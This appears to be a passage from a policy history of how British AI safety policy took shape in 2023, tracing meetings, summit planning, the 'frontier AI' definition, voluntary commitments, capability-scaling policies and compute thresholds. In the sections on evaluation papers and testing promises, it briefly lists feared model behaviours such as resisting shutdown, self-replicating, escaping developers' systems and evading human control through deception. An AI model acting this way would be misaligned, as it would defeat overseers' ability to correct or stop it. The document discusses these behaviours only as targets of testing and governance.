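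Sunak then met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 May, according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave as technology secretary, also attended. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They also discussed safety measures, voluntary steps that the labs were considering, and possible international cooperation on safety and regulation. Sunak called AI the defining technology of the age and cited the white paper as evidence that Britain could adapt quickly. The executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, chiefly on using AI to improve public services.

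The White House wrote its own account, while Downing Street issued a joint statement with the three executives. The companies had therefore agreed to the words "existential threats" and may have suggested them. British officials had already written about existential risks in the March white paper, but only as an example of something for a central team to monitor. In May, the subject was on the prime minister's agenda.

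The guest lists also differed. Pichai, who ran the whole company, represented Google in Washington, and Hassabis, who ran its laboratory, represented it in London. Microsoft was not at the London meeting. Washington had invited large American companies with products on the market, while London had invited the heads of the three labs most closely associated with the goal of building general AI. Other companies were less enthusiastic about AI safety, so any influence Silicon Valley had on Britain came from only part of the industry. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist and once Britain's deputy prime minister, complained that the government's focus on safety was putting people off AI.

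Standing beside Biden on 8 June, Sunak said that the White House had convened the companies and that "we've done the same in Downing Street". This is good evidence that Britain followed an American example in holding the meeting. Testing also appeared in the American account first, as the ability to "evaluate, verify, and validate" AI systems, but the emphasis on existential threats did not appear there.

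American officials could still have influenced that emphasis in private. Sunak and Biden talked about AI at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, a few days before the London meeting, and Sunak later said they had agreed on the need to discuss "guardrails" with other countries. The British government was also talking to more companies than these three. According to the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*, Smith asked industry leaders at Downing Street how Britain could lead in tackling the risks.

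### The extinction statement and the Washington visit

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, as well as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had met Sunak six days earlier. The signatories did not ask for a pause or propose any other remedy, which made the statement easier for the heads of the labs to sign than the March letter and easier for a government to quote.

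On 7 June, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn and cited the experts' warning of the week before. At the summit, countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks, including those from "frontier systems". The announcement also mentioned the G7 talks and Sunak's meeting with what it called the three most advanced frontier AI labs. It included approving quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and the head of Palantir, an American data company that was making London its European headquarters for AI. The announcement was partly an advertisement for Britain as a place to do business, and it credited Brexit with allowing the country to act faster.

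Sunak made this announcement the day before he met Biden. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he hoped to persuade the president that Britain should take a leading role, with a global regulator and a research centre modelled on CERN based there. The CERN idea matches Hogarth's essay of two months earlier, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since CERN is the obvious model for almost any expensive scientific project that countries want to share.

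The two leaders published the Atlantic Declaration on 8 June. It is mostly about the economy, including supply chains, export controls, critical minerals, data and nuclear power. In the UK government's *The Atlantic Declaration*, the two governments promised specific joint projects on quantum technology and telecommunications, but on AI they mainly committed to accelerating cooperation on its "safe and responsible development". The United States welcomed "the Prime Minister's plans" for the summit and committed to attend at a high level. In the passage on AI, the governments did not promise a regulator in London or an international research centre. The passage also records that the United States was working on its own comprehensive approach.

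Biden went further when he spoke to reporters. In *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden (2023) said he was looking to Britain "to lead that effort this fall" by bringing a group of countries together, and that he trusted no country more to find a way through. He said the architects of AI had told him they feared it might get out of hand, and that some worried a machine might begin to think for itself, which he admitted sounded like science fiction. He also asked for watermarks on everything AI produces. The president took the labs' fears seriously, but the remedy he named would help people spot fake pictures and would do nothing about a machine that escapes control.

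Sunak told the same reporters that the experts' letter was a reminder to work urgently, but he also praised a new essay on the benefits of AI by a leading American venture capitalist. He almost certainly meant Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, which dismisses the idea that AI will kill humanity as a category error.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said on the eve of the summit that Sunak had chosen existential risk as its subject to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7, according to a report carried by ITPro Today. The G7 was already discussing rules for companies, and the European Union had its law. Catastrophic risk was a serious subject that no other government had claimed. White had every reason to present the choice as a sensible division of labour, but his explanation fits the announcement's emphasis on British leadership.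 Dunn argues, less flatteringly, that convening other people's discussions was the only role left to Britain because it had let Google buy DeepMind and had no foundation models of its own.

The prime minister kept up the campaign at home. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported on 12 June that he would present Britain to technology leaders as both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation. Six days later he appointed Hogarth to lead the Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave the team a new focus for the coming months, safety research in preparation for the summit, and announced that AI companies had promised the team early or priority access to their models. The budget was still the £100 million that ministers had announced in April, largely to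 spread the use of AI. In September the government told Parliament that it had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Hogarth was a venture capitalist who had warned in a national newspaper about the destruction of the human race. The government hired him two months later, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. His appointment is clearer evidence of a change of priorities than the wording of any press release.

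### What came before each British step

The order of events allows a rough test of the possible influences. The entries on company contact before May depend on Dunn's dates.

| British step | Earlier American government act | Earlier company contact |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 29 March | General guidance on AI, with little on catastrophe | Briefing by OpenAI and Anthropic; Altman's talk with Sunak |
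| £100 million for the Taskforce, 24 April | No direct precedent | The same contacts, with no known link to the Taskforce |
| Downing Street meeting, 24 May | White House meeting, 4 May; G7 talks | The meeting was itself company contact |
| Summit announcement, 7 June | G7 talks in May | Downing Street meeting, two weeks before |
| Hogarth's appointment and the focus on safety research, 18 June | Biden's endorsement of the summit, 8 June | The companies' promise of access to their models |

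Only the Downing Street meeting closely resembles an earlier American act. Biden's support probably made the later steps easier, and officials cited it when they appointed Hogarth. But Sunak announced the summit before Biden publicly endorsed it, and the White House had published nothing in May that gave extinction the same prominence. The original Taskforce and the suggestion about reporting training compute were both in British documents by the end of March, and neither has a known American or company prompt.

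Company contact came before nearly everything else, so its timing alone explains little. The change between the white paper and the summit announcement was that well-known scientists publicly joined the warnings. Hinton resigned, and hundreds of people signed the statement of 30 May. A minister who repeated the labs' fears in February might have seemed eccentric or captured by industry. By June he could cite some of the most respected researchers in the field, as Sunak did. These scientists, the heads of the labs and the charities that organised the letters overlapped so much that Silicon Valley's influence can't be separated from that of a shared community by looking at the dates.

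Their remedies differed more than their warnings did. The March letter called for a pause, with a government moratorium if necessary, and Hogarth wanted lab heads to answer questions under oath. Britain chose voluntary access to models and a conference, which the labs were happy to support. Ministers had already rejected early legislation in the white paper, when they still ranked existential risk as remote, and they had little power to stop American companies from training models in America. Both facts weaken the apparent case that company influence explains Britain's choice.

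## How shared words and shared media carried the argument, 2023

In April 2023 UK ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which they had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. Both terms came from outside government. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the November event, credits "foundation model" to a research centre at Stanford University and says its definition of frontier AI builds on several that "civil society and corporate actors" already used.

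The origin of the term "frontier AI" is uncertain. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) dates the metaphor's use for AI to as early as 2018. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the term came into wider use only recently, in research papers, at the British summit and at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of those papers, one published in May 2023 and the other in July, shared seven authors.

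### Two papers and their authors

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) observed that developers can't reliably predict what a new general-purpose model will be able to do, so somebody has to test it. It proposed two kinds of test. The first measures dangerous capabilities, of which the paper listed nine, including cyberattacks, deception, help with weapons, and the ability to escape the developer's computers and keep running elsewhere. The second measures whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

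The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or it pursued the wrong goals. "Extreme" meant something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Test results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to release the model, what to tell outsiders and how closely to guard the model. The paper contrasted this approach with the European Union's draft law, which sorted AI by its uses, and argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do harm even in a use that looked harmless.

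In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.) turned a similar argument into proposals for government. It described three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. It argued that governments would need to set safety standards, make developers register and report their activities, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of models or even their development. It described self-regulation by companies as a useful first step but probably not enough.

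They also sketched how a developer might grade a model, on a scale running from a chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions to an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a Covid-scale pandemic and order its manufacture without help. They wrote that a developer should not release the most dangerous kind of model and should consider deleting it. They named the United States and Britain as "natural leaders" for such rules.

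| Country | Shevlane and colleagues, May | Anderljung and colleagues, July |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Oxford, Cambridge | Google DeepMind, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge |
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alignment Research Center, Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI, Microsoft, Center for a New American Security, Brookings Institution, Harvard, the universities of Virginia and Washington, UCLA, the law firm Akin Gump and others |
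| Canada | Toronto, Montréal, the AI institute Mila | Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cohere For AI, Centre for International Governance Innovation |
| Authors, by first institution listed | 15 British, 4 American, 2 Canadian | 7 British, 13 American, 4 Canadian |

The British majority on the May paper depends on Google DeepMind, which supplied ten of the fifteen authors in that majority. If the company is counted as American, the paper has an American majority of fourteen instead. The July paper looks more American, but three of its authors listed institutions in both countries, including Markus Anderljung, who belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to a Washington think tank. Jade Leung worked on both papers while she was at OpenAI. The July paper also thanks Allan Dafoe, Toby Shevlane and two senior figures at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, for feedback.

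These author lists are some of the best evidence for the shared-community explanation, because the same people worked out the vocabulary in labs, universities and think tanks on both sides of the Atlantic. They don't prove that everyone agreed. The July paper stated that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim, and its authors disagreed about how to define the frontier.

### How the definition reached the government

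On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a possible lobby for the AI industry and expected it to help shape the rules for its own members. The announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined the models a company had to develop to join. On 25 September the UK government first published its introduction to the summit, and it used the same definition of frontier AI in its October discussion paper.

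President Biden's executive order of 30 October used a different term, putting legal duties on the developers of certain "dual-use foundation models". Export-control officials use "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military applications, so the term grouped AI with machine tools and chemicals.

| Text | Which models it covers | Is possible danger part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Those "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", if they also differ from other models in scale, design or abilities | No |
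| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Powerful foundation models, if they might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, July | Large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | No |
| UK government, September and October | General-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models" | No |
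| Biden's executive order, October | Models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | Yes |

The British definition is very close to the companies', and both also require that a model "can perform a wide variety of tasks". British officials acknowledged building on corporate definitions, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence. This is the clearest case so far of company wording in a British policy document. It is weaker evidence that the idea was the companies' alone, because the promises they had given the White House five days before the Forum's launch also applied to models beyond the current frontier. The companies may have settled on their wording while negotiating with American officials.

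British officials made one substantive change to the Forum's definition by adding the word "match". Read strictly, the original covered only models better than any in existence, which would leave out nearly everything the Forum's members were selling. The addition brought in the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, so the officials' new testers had existing models to test.

UK officials also left danger out of the definition. Some of the July authors had preferred this, because otherwise a regulator must judge how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Officials instead addressed danger in the scope of the summit, which concentrated on misuse and loss of control. Shevlane and colleagues had concentrated on the same two risks and set aside those that depend mainly on the surrounding society. The UK government likewise left misinformation, bias and mass automation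 to other international bodies and to domestic policy. But it departed from the papers by including a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities, which the July authors had deliberately excluded.

The July paper had a stronger influence on Biden's order. The paper gave four examples of dangerous abilities, and the order lists three of them in the same sequence: helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", which the order repeats almost word for word. The order added nuclear and radiological weapons and dropped the fourth example, personalised disinformation. The paper also suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute as a possible threshold for regulation, and the order used the same number.

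A phrase this unusual and a number this specific are evidence of borrowing. Both governments drew on the same small group of texts in the autumn of 2023, but the British took a company's definition, and the Americans took a list of dangers from a paper with many British contributors. This makes it unlikely that Britain got its vocabulary from Washington, especially since the British definition came out five weeks before the American order. The experts who reviewed the British discussion paper in October included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the May paper, and Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July paper.

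### The quarrel over "frontier"

Gina Helfrich, an ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that the term "frontier AI" does harm and that people should stop using it. Other critics have objected to the metaphor or to what it leaves out, or have questioned the term's usefulness in law.

Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor on historical grounds. It argues that the idea of the frontier as land supposedly up for grabs gave American settlers and prospectors permission to exploit whatever they found, and that technology companies use the word to excuse themselves from the law. The argument may have less force in Britain, where “frontier” usually means a guarded border. Shevlane and colleagues used the word in a third sense, the leading edge of research, which developers advance by training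 larger models.

Critics in Britain were more concerned about what the term leaves out. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies technology and society, pointed out that systems far less capable than those at the frontier can cause unexpected harm when people use them in new settings. It wanted a definition of safety that included fairness and justice. In *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues objected to the grand framing. They wrote that governments had talked of a historic turning point and then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and small safety institutes.

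Lawyers have a more practical complaint. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, distinguishes three ways to identify a frontier model, by its training compute, by comparison with other models, or by particular dangerous abilities. The British government chose comparison. A regulator who does that has to keep revising its list of frontier models, and a model that could help someone build a weapon drops off the list once enough better models appear, even though it is still as dangerous. Elizabeth Seger and other researchers have therefore preferred the term "highly-capable foundation models".

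A fixed number has the opposite fault, because it goes out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a set speed, and had to raise the limit six times in a decade as ordinary computers reached it. Anderljung and colleagues expected the same problem with training compute, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and suggested that the threshold might have to fall over time.

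The best argument for keeping the term "frontier AI" is that testers need a name for the most advanced models at a given moment. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls it very helpful for that purpose, but warns against a policy that covers only those models. New abilities tend to appear first in the newest models, and an institute with limited staff has to choose what to test first. That is a good reason to use the term when planning the next month's tests, but a much weaker reason to put it in a statute. Britain has mostly used it for planning tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still has "frontier" in its title, although the institute has changed its own name.

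### One language and two sets of newspapers

British officials could read the pause letter, the extinction statement or a Californian blog on the day it appeared, without translation. The footnotes to the October discussion paper show that they read widely in American sources. The officials based their expectation that a model might soon cost billions on remarks Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made to Logan Bartlett, an American investor with a podcast. They cited a *Wired* report of Sam Altman's remarks at an MIT event for the cost of GPT-4. They also cited blog posts by Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, both of Open Philanthropy, on how quickly AI was improving and when it might match human abilities.

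The same footnotes cite the *Financial Times* and a study by Britain's competition regulator, so the officials were not reading only Americans. But through the podcast, an offhand forecast by the head of a lab became supporting evidence in a British government paper without anyone having to meet a minister.

News also travelled from Britain to America. Longreads, an American site, recommended Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay on "God-like AI". The BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* all publish for Americans as well as for the British. Some stories were hard to assign to one country. Geoffrey Hinton, a Londoner living in Toronto, explained his departure from Google to the *New York Times*, and the BBC interviewed him almost at once.

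A common language helped the argument reach Britain, but it can't explain why Britain acted on it. Officials in Brussels also read English, and Dragos Tudorache was well aware of the pause letter but continued with a European law that dealt mainly with how AI is used. Canadians, Australians and the Irish could hear the same podcasts, but their governments did not hold a world summit.

### What the press printed

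Media attention to AI rose tenfold, from an already high level, in the six months after ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022, according to *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). British policy changed during the same months. The researchers collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the most visited free English-language news publishers, covering the year centred on the launch. They analysed more than 49,000 sentences from these articles, identifying the situation each one described, such as a person giving a warning, and who played which part in it. In the six months after the launch, the coverage came to centre more on experts and political leaders, and it linked AI more closely with danger.

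Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, looked only at Britain. They sorted 671 news headlines about AI and ChatGPT, published between January and May 2023, into themes drawn from the headlines themselves. The coverage was mixed and sometimes paradoxical, with both hope that AI would solve society's problems and warnings of danger. The sample ends just before Rishi Sunak announced the summit, so his publicity for it can't have produced the result. But Roe and Perkins studied only headlines, which are often more alarming than the articles. Lao and You, in *Unraveling generative AI in BBC News*, looked beyond headlines, but their sample was 78 articles from one broadcaster.

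The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in America's *New York Times* and in a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also more nuance and criticism than the common complaint about media hype would suggest.

None of these studies compares the British press with the American. Ryazanov and colleagues grouped publishers by language, Roe and Perkins included no American headlines, and the *New York Times* study included no British paper. Their methods also differ too much for a comparison of their results to reveal national differences. British and American readers both saw a great deal about AI in early 2023, and some of it was frightening. But these studies can't show whether British papers gave extinction more space than American ones or took it up first.

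### What readers made of it, and whether ministers followed

Critics of extinction talk often complain that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

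The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which concerned them more throughout. So the complaint that catastrophic risks distract from immediate harms fails for ordinary readers, at least over the length of an online survey. It could still hold for a government, because a minister has one budget and a limited number of officials, and those organising a summit on loss of control are not drafting rules for lenders.

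The experiments also suggest that public alarm at frightening headlines is an unlikely reason for Sunak's choice of summit subject. If voters cared most about immediate harms, a prime minister who was following them would have held a summit on jobs or misinformation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, also found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Jobs and children worked best. This evidence is from two years later, and opinion may have been different in the alarmed spring of 2023.

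Ministers and their advisers also read the newspapers. A parliamentary committee asked Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, why it had been about safety. According to the UK Parliament's record, he began with the extraordinary investment in AI over the previous eighteen months, the interest it had aroused among the public and policymakers, and the powerful systems that anyone could already use. His answer is compatible with some press influence, but he was explaining the decision afterwards and did not mention any coverage.

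The timing doesn't show whether press coverage prompted government action either. Coverage and government activity rose together, and some of the growing coverage of political leaders reported what governments had just done. If Dunn's sources are right, the labs had also warned Downing Street before most of the alarming headlines appeared. Newspapers therefore probably did more to make the subject respectable than to bring it to Sunak's attention.

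## The White House commitments, the Biden order and their British counterparts, July to October 2023

In the second half of 2023 the American and British governments set out what they wanted from AI companies. On 21 July the White House announced safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 27 October the British government published a list of good practices, along with safety policies from the same seven companies. Three days later President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The texts cover much of the same ground, so a reader can check them for borrowing, which is firmer evidence of alignment than the meetings and headlines of the spring.

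### Eight promises in Washington

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments in a few pages. The companies promised to:

1. Test models before major releases, using their own staff and independent experts who try to misuse or break them, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
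2. Share information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies would limit access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and watch for disloyal insiders.
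4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, with bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and pictures with a watermark or a record of their origin, and build tools to check whether a company's own system made them.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and protect children.
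8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

Catastrophic risk comes up mainly in the testing promise. Testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers is a precaution against loss of control, because such a model would be hard to switch off. Most of the other promises deal with theft, fake pictures, discrimination and ordinary product safety.

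The companies also limited their model-specific promises to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so these promises covered nothing the companies sold when they signed. In September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the promises to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind OpenAI could have signed and never produced a model the promises covered.

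On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House's partial answer was that the commitments were temporary, as the companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called them a bridge to government action and announced that an executive order was coming.

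### The British list and its source

In September, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The policies came out on 27 October alongside the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a long guide to what a good policy might contain. Officials described the guide as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and stressed that none of it was compulsory. The UK government lists policies from the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July, with Google DeepMind answering for Google. The government's press notice of the same day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, listed only six companies and left out Inflection, whose policy presumably arrived late.

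In the guide, British officials openly built on the American commitments but credited the companies. They wrote that six of its nine "processes" were ones "many leading companies committed to in July 2023". They did not name the White House in the text or footnotes, but the date and content leave no doubt that the companies had made those commitments to the American government.

In the table, the numbers give each item's place in its own list.

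| Subject | White House, July | British guide, October |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | No equivalent | 1. Responsible capability scaling |
| Testing | 1. Tests by staff and independent experts for major releases | 2. Tests during and after training and after release, with detailed advice on access for outsiders |
| Sharing information | 2. A forum for companies, with governments involved "as appropriate" | 3. Reports to governments before training, during it and at release |
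| Public reports | 6. A report on each significant new model | 3. A public version of the same reports, without sensitive details |
| Security of model weights | 3. Restricted access, secure storage and a programme against insider threats | 4. Similar measures, plus checks on suppliers, staff screening and plans for incidents |
| Reporting of flaws | 4. Bounties, contests or prizes | 5. A public process for receiving reports, and rules on whom to tell |
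| Marking of AI output | 5. Watermarks or records of origin for sound and pictures, and tools to detect them | 6. Research on marking text as well as pictures and video, and databases of AI output |
| Research on risks | 7. Societal risks, especially discrimination and privacy | 7. The same subjects, with reliability, control, cybersecurity and crime |
| Society's greatest problems | 8. AI for health, climate and education | No equivalent |
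| Misuse after release | No separate promise | 8. Filters, monitoring, checks on customers and plans to withdraw a model |
| Training data | No equivalent | 9. Audits of data and removal of dangerous material |

The six British processes cover seven of the eight American commitments, because British officials combined public reporting with information sharing. They also kept the American order: testing, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, marking of AI-generated content, and research. This shared order would be good evidence of borrowing even if officials had not mentioned the July commitments.

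For these six items, Britain followed a text that the White House had published three months earlier, which is the best support so far for the view that British policy came from Washington. But the promises may not have originated in the White House. When Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May, their joint statement already mentioned voluntary steps that the labs were considering. The companies were discussing such steps with both governments before Biden's officials had settled the wording.

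### How the British guide changed the American promises

British officials wrote far more about outside testing than the White House had. They recommended giving independent testers enough time, versions of the model without safety features, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it a little further). They also wanted testers to be free to discuss their results, within limits. A tester who sees only the finished product can't tell what a criminal could do after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. Sunak had announced his AI Safety Institute the day before, and a government that planned to test models itself would need all these things.

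The guide also divides the tests differently from the White House, which had put them all in one list. It separates dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or weapons, from "controllability issues", a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. Shevlane and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in May, in their paper on testing for extreme risks. British officials therefore borrowed the item from the White House but took part of its structure from researchers at labs, universities and think tanks in both countries.

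The security advice is the most clearly British part of the guide. Officials drew heavily on two domestic bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on threats such as spying and terrorism. They recommended staff screening, supplier checks and board-level responsibility, much as they might to any firm with valuable secrets.

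They were also sceptical of bounties. Engineers can usually patch an ordinary software bug, so it makes sense to pay someone to find it and to publish the details later. A flaw in an AI model may have no clear fix, and publishing it may only help attackers. The guide therefore concentrates on receiving reports and deciding whom to tell.

Britain was sometimes the more demanding of the two governments, but it asked for less on marking AI-generated content. In Washington, the companies had promised to develop and use marks for AI-generated sound and pictures. British officials suggested only that they "explore" watermarks and invest in research, and warned, reasonably, that people could get round every known technique.

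In July the research heading committed the companies to prioritising research on "societal risks posed by AI systems", and named bias, discrimination and privacy. The British heading is shorter and broader, referring only to "risks posed by AI". Officials kept bias and privacy among the topics underneath, so the change is easy to exaggerate, but it is consistent with the government's focus on misuse and loss of control at its upcoming summit.

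### Responsible capability scaling

Officials put their main addition, responsible capability scaling, at the top of the list. It means that a company decides, before it trains a more capable model, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose a lab worries that its next model might help amateurs break into company networks. It chooses a test, perhaps ten hacking exercises, and decides that a model able to solve eight of them would need strong filters and tighter security. It also sets a lower warning line at five, because abilities can jump between one round of testing and the next. It tests the model repeatedly during training. If the model solves five, the lab starts building the precautions. If the model reaches eight before they are ready, the lab pauses training or holds back the release. Once the precautions are in place, the lab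 assesses the remaining risk, since they may not work as well as it hoped.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps come from the guide. Officials also wanted companies to tell governments when a model crossed a threshold, have their boards approve the policy, and let outsiders verify that they were following it. They suggested that companies first release models in small or reversible ways, since nobody can recall weights after publishing them.

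Under the British guide, a company should respond to test results as it had decided earlier, when it had less money at stake. The White House commitments of July included no such requirement. A company could keep all eight, find that its model was dangerous, report the fact and release the model anyway. But under the British guide, the company still chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged whether its precautions were good enough. Officials also admitted that testing was too immature for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably.

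The idea came from outside Whitehall, and officials wrote in their press notice that several companies were already putting it into practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policies to September 2023, a month before the British guide. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests models, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which officials thanked for contributing to the guide. Six of the ten entries in the acknowledgements are British, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and four are American. Officials also showed the text to the companies before publishing it.

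Britain's most distinctive addition to the White House's list therefore came from companies and researchers, mostly in California, and British officials were the first to include it in a government list. They would have had no reason to add it if they had only been following Washington, so it is better evidence of influence from Silicon Valley or the shared community, though the acknowledgements don't show which.

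The labs disagreed about the name. Anthropic called its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. In the policy it wrote for the British summit, OpenAI (2023) preferred "Preparedness Framework" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. The British term, "responsible capability scaling", avoids that objection because it refers to scaling capability rather than size.

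OpenAI's policy also shows how closely the two governments' requests matched from a company's perspective. Under headings close to the British ones, OpenAI reported what it had done "since making the voluntary commitments" in July. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it wrote that those commitments centrally included the risks the British summit focused on. OpenAI could thus use one set of promises for both governments, which gave it a good reason to welcome the similarity between their requests.

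### The reporting duty in Biden's order

On 30 October Biden went beyond voluntary promises with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, he gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models".

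A company had to report its current and planned training, including how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers; who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them; and the results of its red-teaming. Until official testing guidance was ready, these results had to include anything the company had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These four subjects come first, in the same order, in the list of tests that the companies had promised in July. Biden's officials had turned part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty to report, and left the fifth subject, bias, out of that duty. Companies had to report the results of any such tests they ran, but they still didn't have to run them.

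Under the order, the commerce secretary was to set and update the technical conditions that determined which companies had to report. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so probably none of them would have reached the general threshold.

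A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads in training. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. It takes about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

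6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is a little over a third of the American threshold, so the company would not have to report the model on grounds of compute, although it would be above the European Union's later threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. To reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the company would need about 42 trillion tokens, or a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters trained on the same text. A biological model with 10 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold for such models after about 1.7 trillion tokens. A company can do this calculation before it starts training, which makes compute a practical trigger for a duty to report plans, but the result does not show whether the finished model is dangerous.

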